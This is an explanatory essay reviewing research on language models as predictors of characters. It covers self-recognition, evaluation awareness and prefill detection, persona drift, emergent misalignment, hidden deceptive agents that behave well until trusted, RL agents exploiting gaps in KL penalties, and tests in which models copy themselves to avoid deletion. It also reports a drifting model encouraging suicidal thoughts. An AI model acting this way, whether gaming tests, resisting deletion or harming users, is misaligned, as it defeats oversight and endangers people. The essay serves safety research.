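Greenblatt had seen models fall into repetitive loops even at temperature 1. A loop should push the entropy towards zero, so the flat average suggests that most of these rollouts did not loop. The average is only weak evidence about his forecast, because a rollout can become steadily less plausible while the model remains just as uncertain at every step. The experiment also used a model much less capable than the best current ones.

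In the assistant version of Llama, by contrast, β was strongly negative in the chat format, so entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The experimenters measured this only where an answer begins, but it suggests that an assistant becomes more certain just by reading the start of its own answer.

### Telling their own text from other text

The assistant's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Web text also covers other subjects and lacks the chat format, so G. and Lindsey had five assistants answer the same 20 prompts and measured each one's entropy on its own answers and the others'. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion.

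When the base version of Llama read the same answers, the ones by the Llama assistant no longer stood out. This is limited evidence about base models, because the base version had not written those answers. In a test on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, each version read its own text. The base model showed no advantage on its own text. After training on sample answers, the model showed an advantage, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Training on people's preferences between answers extended the advantage to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers increased it.

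Surprisingly, the first two of these stages produce the effect even though they don't train a model on answers it is currently generating. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own tokens become less surprising, which lowers the entropy further.

A model could have lower entropy on its own text without recognizing that it wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested recognition directly by showing the Llama assistant one-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 of each kind, and asking whether it had written them. The assistant gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries. The probability was near zero for human summaries and famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although it was 0.16 in another run with 20 human summaries. The model also has low entropy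 on famous texts, so low entropy alone can't explain its answers.

The assistant was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as it was about its own. Llama therefore seems to recognise the kind of text it could have written, but has no information about who actually wrote it. Barnes was right that later models would pick up on such things, but these experiments found a change in confidence, not a tendency to imitate older models.

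A pure predictor has no settled continuation for text it has identified as its own, because whatever it predicts becomes correct. Post-training can give the model habits that settle what it writes. G. and Lindsey asked the assistant and base versions to think of a food and explain why they found it interesting, and did the same for sports, philosophers and five other subjects, 50 times each. In every subject, the assistant named fewer different things than the base model and repeated its most common answer more often. When the researchers began the answer with a different topic, the assistant's entropy rose, which suggests that its topic was already determined before the first word. The base model is therefore the better choice for simulating many people who name different foods, but the researchers did not compare either version's answers with those of real people.

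G. also assigned the model characters. As the plain Assistant, the model claimed as its own nearly all the summaries it had written as a librarian (0.89) and almost none of those it had written as a pirate (0.05). Two characters could also differ in how often they claimed each other's summaries. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

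For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of a claim was how much lower the text's entropy was under the character's prompt than under the Assistant's. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and the Assistant remained among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. So a model told "You are a dragon" may still use the Assistant as its standard of comparison. G. proposes that the model compares the character and the Assistant as competing hypotheses about who wrote the text, but calls this speculative.

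Another experiment fits the idea that a model infers the source of a text as it reads. Llama answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, and then read the answer under a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original character prompt. The difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens, as expected if each line written in character made that character more probable.

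### Prompts that come from a tester

Developers test an assistant to learn how it will treat ordinary users, so many test prompts imitate ordinary requests. If the model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Marks and colleagues describe a harmless case created by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained an open model, Llama Nemotron, on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. Type hints are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The model then added them when the prompt stated that it was under evaluation, and also when it could infer this.

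Testers also often prefill a model's answer, meaning they write its first words themselves, as they did when Claude named paperclips as its secret goal. G. and Lindsey asked the Llama assistant to think of something, began its answer with a topic of their own, and then had it report whether anyone had prefilled the answer. In five subjects, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey had picked these subjects because short prefills reliably triggered detection there, so the range doesn't measure how often the model misses a prefill.

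G. and Lindsey tested what the verdict depends on by replacing the activations the model had stored for the user's prompt. For example, if the prompt was "Think of a food" and the experimenters had started the answer with "Haggis is", they swapped in the activations for a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the answer with the prompt only when it has to report. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, which is a problem for tests that rely on prefills.

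If the model is predicting text, recognising a test is a case of the unintended source. The tester means the prompt to pass for a user's request, but the model correctly infers that a tester wrote it and continues with what an AI would do in a test. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a tester, and some contrived detail is 500 times as common in tests as in other requests. After reading the detail, a good predictor should put the chance of a test at about one third. A better predictor is more likely to fail in this way because it misses fewer clues.

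An assistant could also learn to treat tests differently without inferring anything about who wrote the prompt. Post-training consists largely of scored episodes, and a model could learn habits for prompts that resemble them. Either way, a tester can look for the effect by adding or removing the clues and leaving the task unchanged, as one could with the type hints. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic also monitors its models' activations for signs of evaluation awareness before release.

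### Training as evidence about a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues implies that one can reason about an assistant as a character whom the underlying model learned to simulate from human writing. Post-training then works largely by changing which character the model takes the Assistant to be. In its strictest form, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", each training example acts as a piece of evidence:

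p(character | examples) ∝ p(character) · Π p(answer | request, character)

The product runs over the training examples. Characters who would probably have given those answers gain weight, and the rest lose it.

This explains why a model trained to put security holes into code that users asked for in good faith may start expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. A malicious programmer is more likely to have written such code than a conscientious one, so the training raises the probability the model gives to malicious characters. If the users explicitly ask for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the same training answers are not evidence for either, and the broad change mostly does not appear.

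Training a model on statements about a character can have a similar effect to training it on examples of the character's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

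Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human, though probably nobody trained them to. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Most characters in human writing are people, so a model simulating a character may well claim to have a body and possessions.

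Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Researchers can split a network's activations into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Some features respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in ordinary writing, and strengthening them makes the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic too. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because current methods may have more trouble interpreting features first learned in post-training.

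They think the strict form goes somewhat too far. Adversarial strings are still hard for it to explain, because gibberish isn't obvious evidence about anyone's character. It is also disputed whether post-training mostly brings out what a base model already has. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in ordinary text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire new abilities from hard chess puzzles.

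The result of a coin-flip experiment is harder to explain. The prompt is written as the user's turn, in which a coin flip decides whether the user gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem (heads) or a request for help with mass poisoning (tails). The text stops just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it systematically favoured the side that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model usually gave each side about a 50% chance.

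This is a wrong prediction about a coin, and post-training caused the error. The line is the user's, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect it. An assistant therefore may not predict other people's words as its base model did, although it often seems to. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook in which the sentence might have appeared.

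Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. On what they call the operating system view, the underlying model is a neutral engine and only the characters it runs have goals. The opposite view is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, post-training might have produced a simple mechanism that picks characters for a purpose none of them has. For instance, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user got bored. The model might also be predicting a whole story about an AI assistant, in which a sincerely helpful character later goes bad because stories often go that way. Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far, including the coin, does little to decide between these views.

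### Drift away from the Assistant

Even if post-training selects a character, the model may not stay with it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure this in three open models, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the model's activations for each role and did the same for its ordinary answers. The axis is the direction from the average over all roles to the average for the ordinary Assistant.

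Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant's end, while bards, hermits and ghosts lie near the opposite end. When the experimenters pushed activations away from the Assistant, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. Qwen, prompted as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. A strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose.

Much of this seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added the direction to two base models and had them complete a sentence about their job, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. This supports the claim that developers select the Assistant from characters the base model already has.

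Lu and colleagues studied drift by having another AI play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one exchange with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

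This doesn't look much like the accumulating errors that Barnes expected. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. A predictor of human writing ought to write as a different speaker when the user asks what the air tastes like when the tokens run out than when the user asks about software tests. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user says next.

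Models also tended to give more harmful answers when they were further from the Assistant. The experimenters had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The models' position on the axis in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The role mattered too, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

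Lu and colleagues could limit the drift by editing the activations h at several layers while the model ran:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation h extends along it, and τ is the minimum for that measure. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the edit adds 3v to h. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already above 5, nothing changes. With a well-chosen minimum, the edit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character, with no loss on tests of ability. It would presumably also make a model worse at simulating anyone unlike the Assistant.

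### False beliefs attributed to Qwen3

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether an assistant predicts what its character would do, including the character's mistakes, or is the character and uses everything it knows to act on the character's values.

For each false belief, the experimenters generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, stating that Qwen3 holds the belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was that a certain enzyme complex works without lipoic acid. They trained Qwen3 on these documents, mixed with twice as many ordinary web pages. They then asked it eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the enzyme, and another model graded the answers.

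A false answer about the enzyme could also mean that the model had come to believe the claim, so the researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, that it was Claude, or that it should role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. A model that predicts what its assigned character would say should get the enzyme wrong as Qwen3 and right as Claude.

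After training, the model reported Qwen3's supposed error under every prompt. It made the error itself more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play. Other harmless beliefs mostly gave the same pattern. However, the model largely did not adopt a false belief about haemoglobin, and it claimed that the Great Wall of China is visible from space equally often as Claude and as Qwen3. The Great Wall claim is a popular misconception, which may have obscured a difference between the two.

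The effect was much smaller for harmful beliefs. One set of documents stated that Qwen3 thinks nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous compound, forms only in industrial conditions, when it actually forms at room temperature. The model seldom repeated this claim. The system therefore appears to take harm to the user into account. A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, in which one part of the network predicts the character and another suppresses certain kinds of false or dangerous statements. The model could then still be a predictor, with a filter on its output.

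When the experimenters put the documents in the prompt, the model accepted that Qwen3 makes the mistake but never made it itself. They suspect that safety training makes a model less likely to take on odd behaviour that a user's message describes, and they call their set-up for this part crude. Training also used far more text, about 20 million tokens on each belief, compared with at most 30,000 in the prompts.

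Another experiment tested whether a model can simulate a character that lacks some of the model's knowledge. The experimenters taught the model facts from 2025, and also that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A faithful simulation of Qwen3 should therefore decline to answer questions about 2025. The model declined 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3. Before learning the facts, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time. Whether it answered depended mostly on whether it had learned the answer, and very little on Qwen3's knowledge cutoff.

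The experimenters had expected much stronger effects and regard the result as negative. They conclude that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. Even the moderate effects may overstate how much the model predicts, because a system prompt that names Qwen3 could act as an instruction to play that part. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a person with a false belief, because the model can represent the belief exactly and still answer from its own knowledge.

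### Historical characters and modern knowledge

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the same problem with 15 historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and also examined the model's internals. For each figure, they collected 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, as well as false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

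The researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model treats as true, the score for the claim that the aether exists should move towards 1. They also had the model assert a statement in character, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree, and asked it questions whose answers depend on whether the statement is true.

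The table gives results for Llama 3.3. The model in the first row had trained on 300 sample answers in character. The model in the second row had trained with a more thorough method, in which it also learns to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones and trains on the character's descriptions of itself. The model in the last row had trained on bad medical advice and become broadly malicious. Its false statements were different and included denials of historical atrocities.

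| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model in the first row identified itself as the character 98% of the time, and it often stayed in character while taking the statement back. Prompting alone, without training, also changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe's reading.

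This is a wrong prediction of how Darwin would respond. When the character would have accepted a statement, the same model defended it 65% of the time if it was true and 14% of the time if it was false. The real people could not have known which of their beliefs would turn out to be false, so they should have defended both kinds about equally, except where a belief was already in dispute. Modern knowledge is affecting how the model plays the character, as it affected forecasts that models had to make from an earlier date. The character did make some difference, because the model almost never (0.5% of the time) defended false statements that the person would have rejected.

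Thorough character training brought the model closer to the person's real outlook. It also made Llama treat some modern truths as less true, which the lighter methods did not do. Qwen 3 8B, the smaller of the two models, changed less.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to whether the model treats it as true. The scores give some reason to worry about this. After the lighter training, the old false beliefs averaged 0.43, but the training had added only 0.05 of that, so the rest must have been there before the model took on any character. This may be because respectable old theories sound more like facts than ordinary falsehoods do. The probe did predict behaviour to some extent. The model had about a 27% chance of standing by a statement that scored one standard deviation above the average, compared with about 7%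 for a statement equally far below.

### Two readings of emergent misalignment

The models that turn malicious after training on insecure code or bad medical advice are examples of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a change of character. If it is, that supports the view that an assistant is a conditioned predictor. If training instead damages or rebuilds something deeper, knowing the characters in human writing will help less in predicting what the model does.

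Marks and colleagues interpret this as a change of character. As evidence, they cite the effect of asking for the insecure code explicitly and an experiment on GPT-4o by Wang and others (2025). Wang and others found a feature inside the model that became more active after such training and that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the model more malicious, and weakening it made the model less so. The training thus seems to have drawn on representations of villains that were already in the model.

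Sturgeon and colleagues suggest instead that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its view of the world. In their experiments, playing a character barely changed the model's sense of what is true, but emergent misalignment changed it considerably. It also turned the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements, which had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original direction, where 1 means no change. Extra training does not seem to explain the difference, because a model trained to play a character, using the same recipe and as many examples, still changed less than the malicious models.

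The contrast is less clear than it seems, because training a character can also cause a large internal change. Thorough character training turned the direction even further, to an average similarity of 0.40. The two cases also aren't quite parallel, because a model told to be Darwin may be simulating an Assistant who plays Darwin and still knows that there is no aether. Bad medical advice in the Assistant's own voice is evidence about the Assistant itself, since there is no separate actor who knows the correct facts.

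The changes are also fairly consistent with the models playing a character. Denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them moved furthest towards "true" in all three models tested, while neutral false statements hardly moved. General damage to the models' knowledge should have affected both. The malicious Llama also defended false statements more often than ordinary true ones (56% against 35%), so it had not just become more likely to defend any statement.

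But these models gave malicious answers to only 6% to 13% of open-ended questions. If training were exact conditioning, thousands of examples of harmful advice should have left little doubt about who was speaking. The account could still hold if most of the probability went to characters who are bad only at medicine, but this explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the share in advance. A more direct test would be to train a character who denies atrocities, using the thorough method, and check whether the same statements move by the same amount as they do after training on bad medical advice.

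## What the failures mean for arguments about simulated agents

Some arguments about AI safety rely on a language model to predict what a person or an AI would do in a situation that has not happened. Each argument works only if the model is accurate on a particular kind of prompt, and accuracy on ordinary text is not enough.

### Predicting trustworthy researchers

Hubinger and colleagues propose using a predictive model for work that people find hard, with AI safety research as their main example. A user would give the model the beginning of a document that good human researchers might have written, instead of asking it to act as an assistant. If those researchers are trustworthy, an accurate prediction of their work should be trustworthy too.

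The argument assumes that the model is accurate on prompts describing research far better than any that exists, and that the model attributes this research to people. Hubinger and colleagues mostly take the accuracy for granted. They worry mainly that the model will attribute the research to another AI and predict that AI's output.

In one experiment, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article about the future of AI and then completed a sentence saying who had written it. The model answered "an AI writer". When the same sentence came at the start of the article, it named "Sophia". The model may have recognised the article as the work of an AI, but its fine-tuning could also have inclined it to answer "an AI writer". In G. and Lindsey's more recent experiments, assistants reacted differently to their own text, but base models showed little sign of doing so.

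The attribution matters most when a prompt describes something people are unlikely to achieve. Suppose the prompt presents a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, published a year from now. People might have found one. Or a deceptive superintelligence might have published a text that only looks like a solution, in order to manipulate its readers. Let a be the probability the model gives to such an AI existing, and h the probability it gives to people finding a solution in time. If the AI would certainly have published the text, then

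odds of AI to people ≈ a / h

If a is 1 in 10,000 and h is 1 in a million (both numbers are made up), the AI is 100 times as likely to be the source.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would certainly publish this text. If the AI would publish it in only one of 1,000 cases, people become ten times as likely as the AI to have published it. Hubinger and colleagues defend the assumption by supposing that the AI knows which prompts users will choose and can arrange for the world to match them.

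A model that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities. The harm the text could do presumably depends on how good the imitation is. But a model too weak to imitate such an AI is probably also too weak to predict research far beyond what people have done.

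One remedy is a prompt that makes advanced AI less likely, such as a report of a nuclear war that set back civilisation but left enough researchers to continue for decades. Suppose the model gives the war a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the survivors a 1 in 10 chance of finding a solution. The human explanation then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as the AI explanation, so the odds against it fall from 100 to 1 to even. However, an AI that already exists could have faked the reports of the war. On these assumptions, no description of events can reduce the chance that the AI is the source below *a*.

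Training only on older text would reduce *a* itself, because a superintelligence is less likely to have existed when people wrote that text, but it would also leave out useful data. A user could instead ask a current model about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. However, the model's training data shows that no such war happened, and the experiments with earlier dates suggest that this kind of information keeps affecting its predictions.

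Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. If some remained, the model would be less likely to learn this. Even if none did, a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted.

Another option is to divide the research into many short tasks, each of which people could plausibly finish soon. Users could not feed the results of one task into the next, because the prompt would then show a year's worth of research appearing overnight, which is even less likely than the same research appearing in a year. Taking many samples also increases the chance that the model predicts a malign AI at least once. If each sample has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of this, the chance over 1,000 samples is 63%. But the samples might not be independent. If the model predicts with high confidence whether such AIs are likely,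 nearly all of its samples will have the same kind of source, and more samples will add little risk.

As a fallback, Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can do makes it more likely to predict text written by an AI, without any benefit. The researchers accept that conditioning cannot safely produce work that no conceivable human society could produce.

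These remedies change which source the model infers, but they do not make its predictions more accurate. Even if the model attributes a solution to people, it may still write one that looks right but is wrong. There may be no settled answer to what researchers would write thirty years after a nuclear war. The proposal is most plausible for work that competent people already do and can check, which is much less than its supporters hoped for.

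### A simulator without aims

On the simulator account, only the simulated characters have aims, not the rule that generates them. Some readers find this reassuring because it seems enough to choose a harmless character. That conclusion assumes that the model keeps predicting text on every prompt, including prompts that reveal that its training is over.

Scherlis, in *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, argues that this view adds new problems without removing the old ones. Scherlis uses two standard terms. Outer alignment fails when developers get a good solution to a task, but the task was not what they really wanted done. Inner alignment fails when the solution does well on the task only because it serves some other aim. Both can happen to a character and to the simulator:

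| | Outer alignment fails | Inner alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Developers reward answers that look truthful to a hurried reviewer, and get a flatterer. | A prompt introduces "Joe", who is uncannily good at a difficult science. The model infers that Joe is a schemer trying to earn people's trust. |
| Simulator | A user asks how to solve world hunger, and the model adds twenty more hard questions. | An agent hidden in the model predicts text well until people rely on it. |

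In the Joe and world hunger examples, the model may be perfectly predicting text from a source the user didn't intend. One reader therefore preferred to classify the Joe example as an outer failure of the simulator, since prediction is the wrong task if it makes schemers easy to simulate by accident.

Scherlis is most concerned about the hidden agent. Suppose training is a search for any program that predicts the training text. One such program simulates Azazel, a demon who wants to make paperclips. The program tells him he is inside a language model and outputs whatever he chooses. During training, he predicts every token as well as he can, because otherwise the search would reject the program. Once the prompts show that training is over and that people use the model for important decisions, he stops predicting and works towards making paperclips.

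Azazel's later output would be a wrong prediction that no test on ordinary training text could reveal. As in Greenblatt's hash example, the model behaves well while a certain check succeeds and can do anything once the check fails. Low loss therefore does not rule out an agent like Azazel, but it gives no reason to expect one.

Scherlis claims in a footnote, without arguing for it, that a search for simple programs would select a demon who wants paperclips over an angel who wants to solve the problem, because the demon is easier to specify. One reader replied that a program that just predicts text must be simpler than one that simulates a genius who predicts text for other reasons. Another pointed out that training does not draw programs at random and keep those with a low loss.

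The reply about simplicity seems largely right. Azazel needs everything a plain predictor needs, or the ability to work it out, plus a goal and a strategy. Being simpler than an angel doesn't help him if a plain predictor is simpler than both. A defender of Scherlis could answer that a compact reasoner might work out how to predict text and so take up less space than a large collection of learned patterns. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that training finds such a reasoner. One reader, who granted that the evidence either way was weak, gave a 75% chance that training a GPT-like model without fine-tuning does not tend to produce such agents.

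Some readers also doubted that current networks could run the necessary search, because the activations in their middle layers are already close to predictions of the next token. Another reader agreed, but thought the same limit would prevent these networks from simulating researchers in the detail that safety proposals require. Networks that could simulate researchers that well might also be able to contain an Azazel. If so, the weakness of current networks is no reason to dismiss the hidden agent when a proposal relies on much stronger networks for research.

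A predictor can also cause harm without a hidden agent or a malicious character. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A model that accounts for its own influence could output whichever forecast is most likely to make itself true, even though nobody asked for that outcome.

The training data do not determine whether a model should account for how its own prediction affects the outcome. They contain no cases in which the prediction changed the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't, so the loss is the same either way. Hubinger and colleagues consider having people commit to ignoring the forecast if a randomly drawn number takes a certain value, then asking the model what happens in that case. They are pessimistic about this, partly because other AI systems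 in the predicted world might still react to what the model would have said.

### Keeping a trained agent close to a trusted person

Developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning. Because the reward only roughly captures what they want, they penalise the trained model, or agent, for diverging from the base model, as measured by D(agent ‖ base). The base model predicts people, so if those people would never do something terrible, an agent that stays close to the base model should not do it either. This assumes that the base model gives terrible actions about the same low probability as those people have of taking them, even in situations nobody has met before.

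If the base model gives a course of action probability q, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of ln(1/q). With a total budget of 10 nats, the agent can always take any course of action that the base model gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. The penalty would work well if the base model gave terrible actions far lower probabilities than that.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why an agent can be far from a trusted person even if the agent is close to a base model and the base model is close to the person. Suppose that the person never presses a certain button, but the base model presses it 1% of the time. This error adds only 0.01 nats to the base model's loss. An agent that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the person.

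Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, and gives each one a prior weight of about 2 to the power of minus the length of its program in bits. Take some event E that has never happened. For every hypothesis ν there is another, ν′, that agrees with ν until E happens and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. The program for ν′ is longer by at most

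Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the agent's reward function. The third term is for a number that the search for a high-reward strategy needs: the reward v it aims for, multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant d covers the code for the search and the switch.

The weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). The agent can then pursue its reward with about Δ bits of divergence, however trustworthy the people were.

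More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem describes an imitator that nobody can build, and Δ need not be small. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would incur a penalty of 693 nats, so a lifetime limit of 20 nats would probably prevent it. But developers usually set the penalty per token, and an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which is more than enough to allow the switch. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the agent is capable enough to obtain it. Cohen and colleagues argue that both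 are plausible for advanced agents.

A small experiment with Mixtral, an open base model, tested for a similar effect. An agent played a teacher, and the base model played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a separate program. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides had fallen silent, the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

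Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model gives silence too much probability and the agent exploits the error. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test whether the best strategies for getting reward are simple in general, and it used Mixtral, which is now an old model.

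The theorem shows that a perfectly rational imitator can be wrong about the people it imitates. Its data justify keeping some probability on the switch. This does little harm when the imitator acts by itself, because it rarely makes the switch. An agent that searches for high reward causes the harm, because it seeks out the imitator's errors that most increase its reward.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the leading hypotheses about the trusted person. If one hypothesis gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator gives them 40% and 30%. It asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as one of the leading hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so staying close to the imitator also means staying close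 to that person. It would ask for help less often over time. Nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

### From a contrived scenario to ordinary use

Testers often put an assistant in an invented situation to find out what it would do in a real one. For example, they might tell it that its company will delete it tonight, and leave a file containing a password it could use to copy itself to another computer. They may conclude that it would resist deletion in ordinary use if it makes the copy, and that it is safe if it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the model responds to a description of these events as it would to the events themselves.

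The model may infer a source for the prompt that the testers did not intend. In fiction, a threatened AI often happens to find a password, so the model may copy itself as the AI in such a story would. Claude's secret goal of making paperclips probably had a similar origin. The convenient password could instead suggest a test, and the model might then behave as AIs are supposed to in tests. Inferring a story makes the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, while inferring a test can make it look safer.

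Wrong predictions can also cause either false alarm or false reassurance. Something odd in the prompt may disrupt the model's usual behaviour, as strings of gibberish can, and make it do something it would not do on any normal prompt. Or the model may leave the password alone only because it failed to work out what the password was for. A more capable successor might work this out, so the result would not apply to it.

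If neither the training text nor post-training determines what the Assistant does when a company threatens to delete it, copies of the model trained from different random starting points may act differently. An alarming or reassuring test result from one copy would then be weak evidence about how the other copies or the next version would act.

An alarming result can matter even when its explanation is harmless. If an assistant with real access copies itself because it is continuing a story, the copy still exists. The result shows that at least one prompt produces the action, and users may write similar prompts. It does not show that the model has a lasting wish to survive, which would also affect its behaviour in situations unlike the story. A reassuring result supports even less, because it covers one prompt and the conclusion is about all the others.

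### Checking prompts and avoiding unfamiliar ones

Without the general assumption, a user can still check the particular prompt an argument relies on. In the deletion scenario, testers could make the password less convenient and the company's messages more ordinary while keeping the same opportunity to escape. If the model stops copying itself, the story probably explains its behaviour better than a wish to survive does. If the model still copies itself across many versions, a lasting tendency becomes more likely.

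For the research proposal, a user could ask the model to estimate the probability of a nuclear war before relying on a prompt that describes one. Hubinger and colleagues think such estimates should be possible to get for future events but much harder for alternative versions of the present. The question is also a prompt, so the answer could be inaccurate or come from an unintended source.

It also helps to stay near prompts that the training data covers well. Short, ordinary tasks have more real examples to compare with, and an agent could hand unfamiliar situations over to a person, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. But unfamiliar situations are hard to recognise, and trusting the model only on text to which it gives a high probability can fail.

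In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They searched for stories that scored as very hard to read. In one, a rhinoceros has a friend named "Trurururu", and the name grows longer until the text is little more than the syllable "ru". A person would be very unlikely to write this, but the model gave it a high probability because each repetition makes the next one more likely. A filter based on the model's probabilities would therefore let this text through.

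### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Researchers may be able to estimate the probability of a behaviour even if it is too rare to appear in tests. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each of a million prompts, it has a 63% chance of occurring at least once, but a test on a thousand of those prompts would almost certainly miss it.

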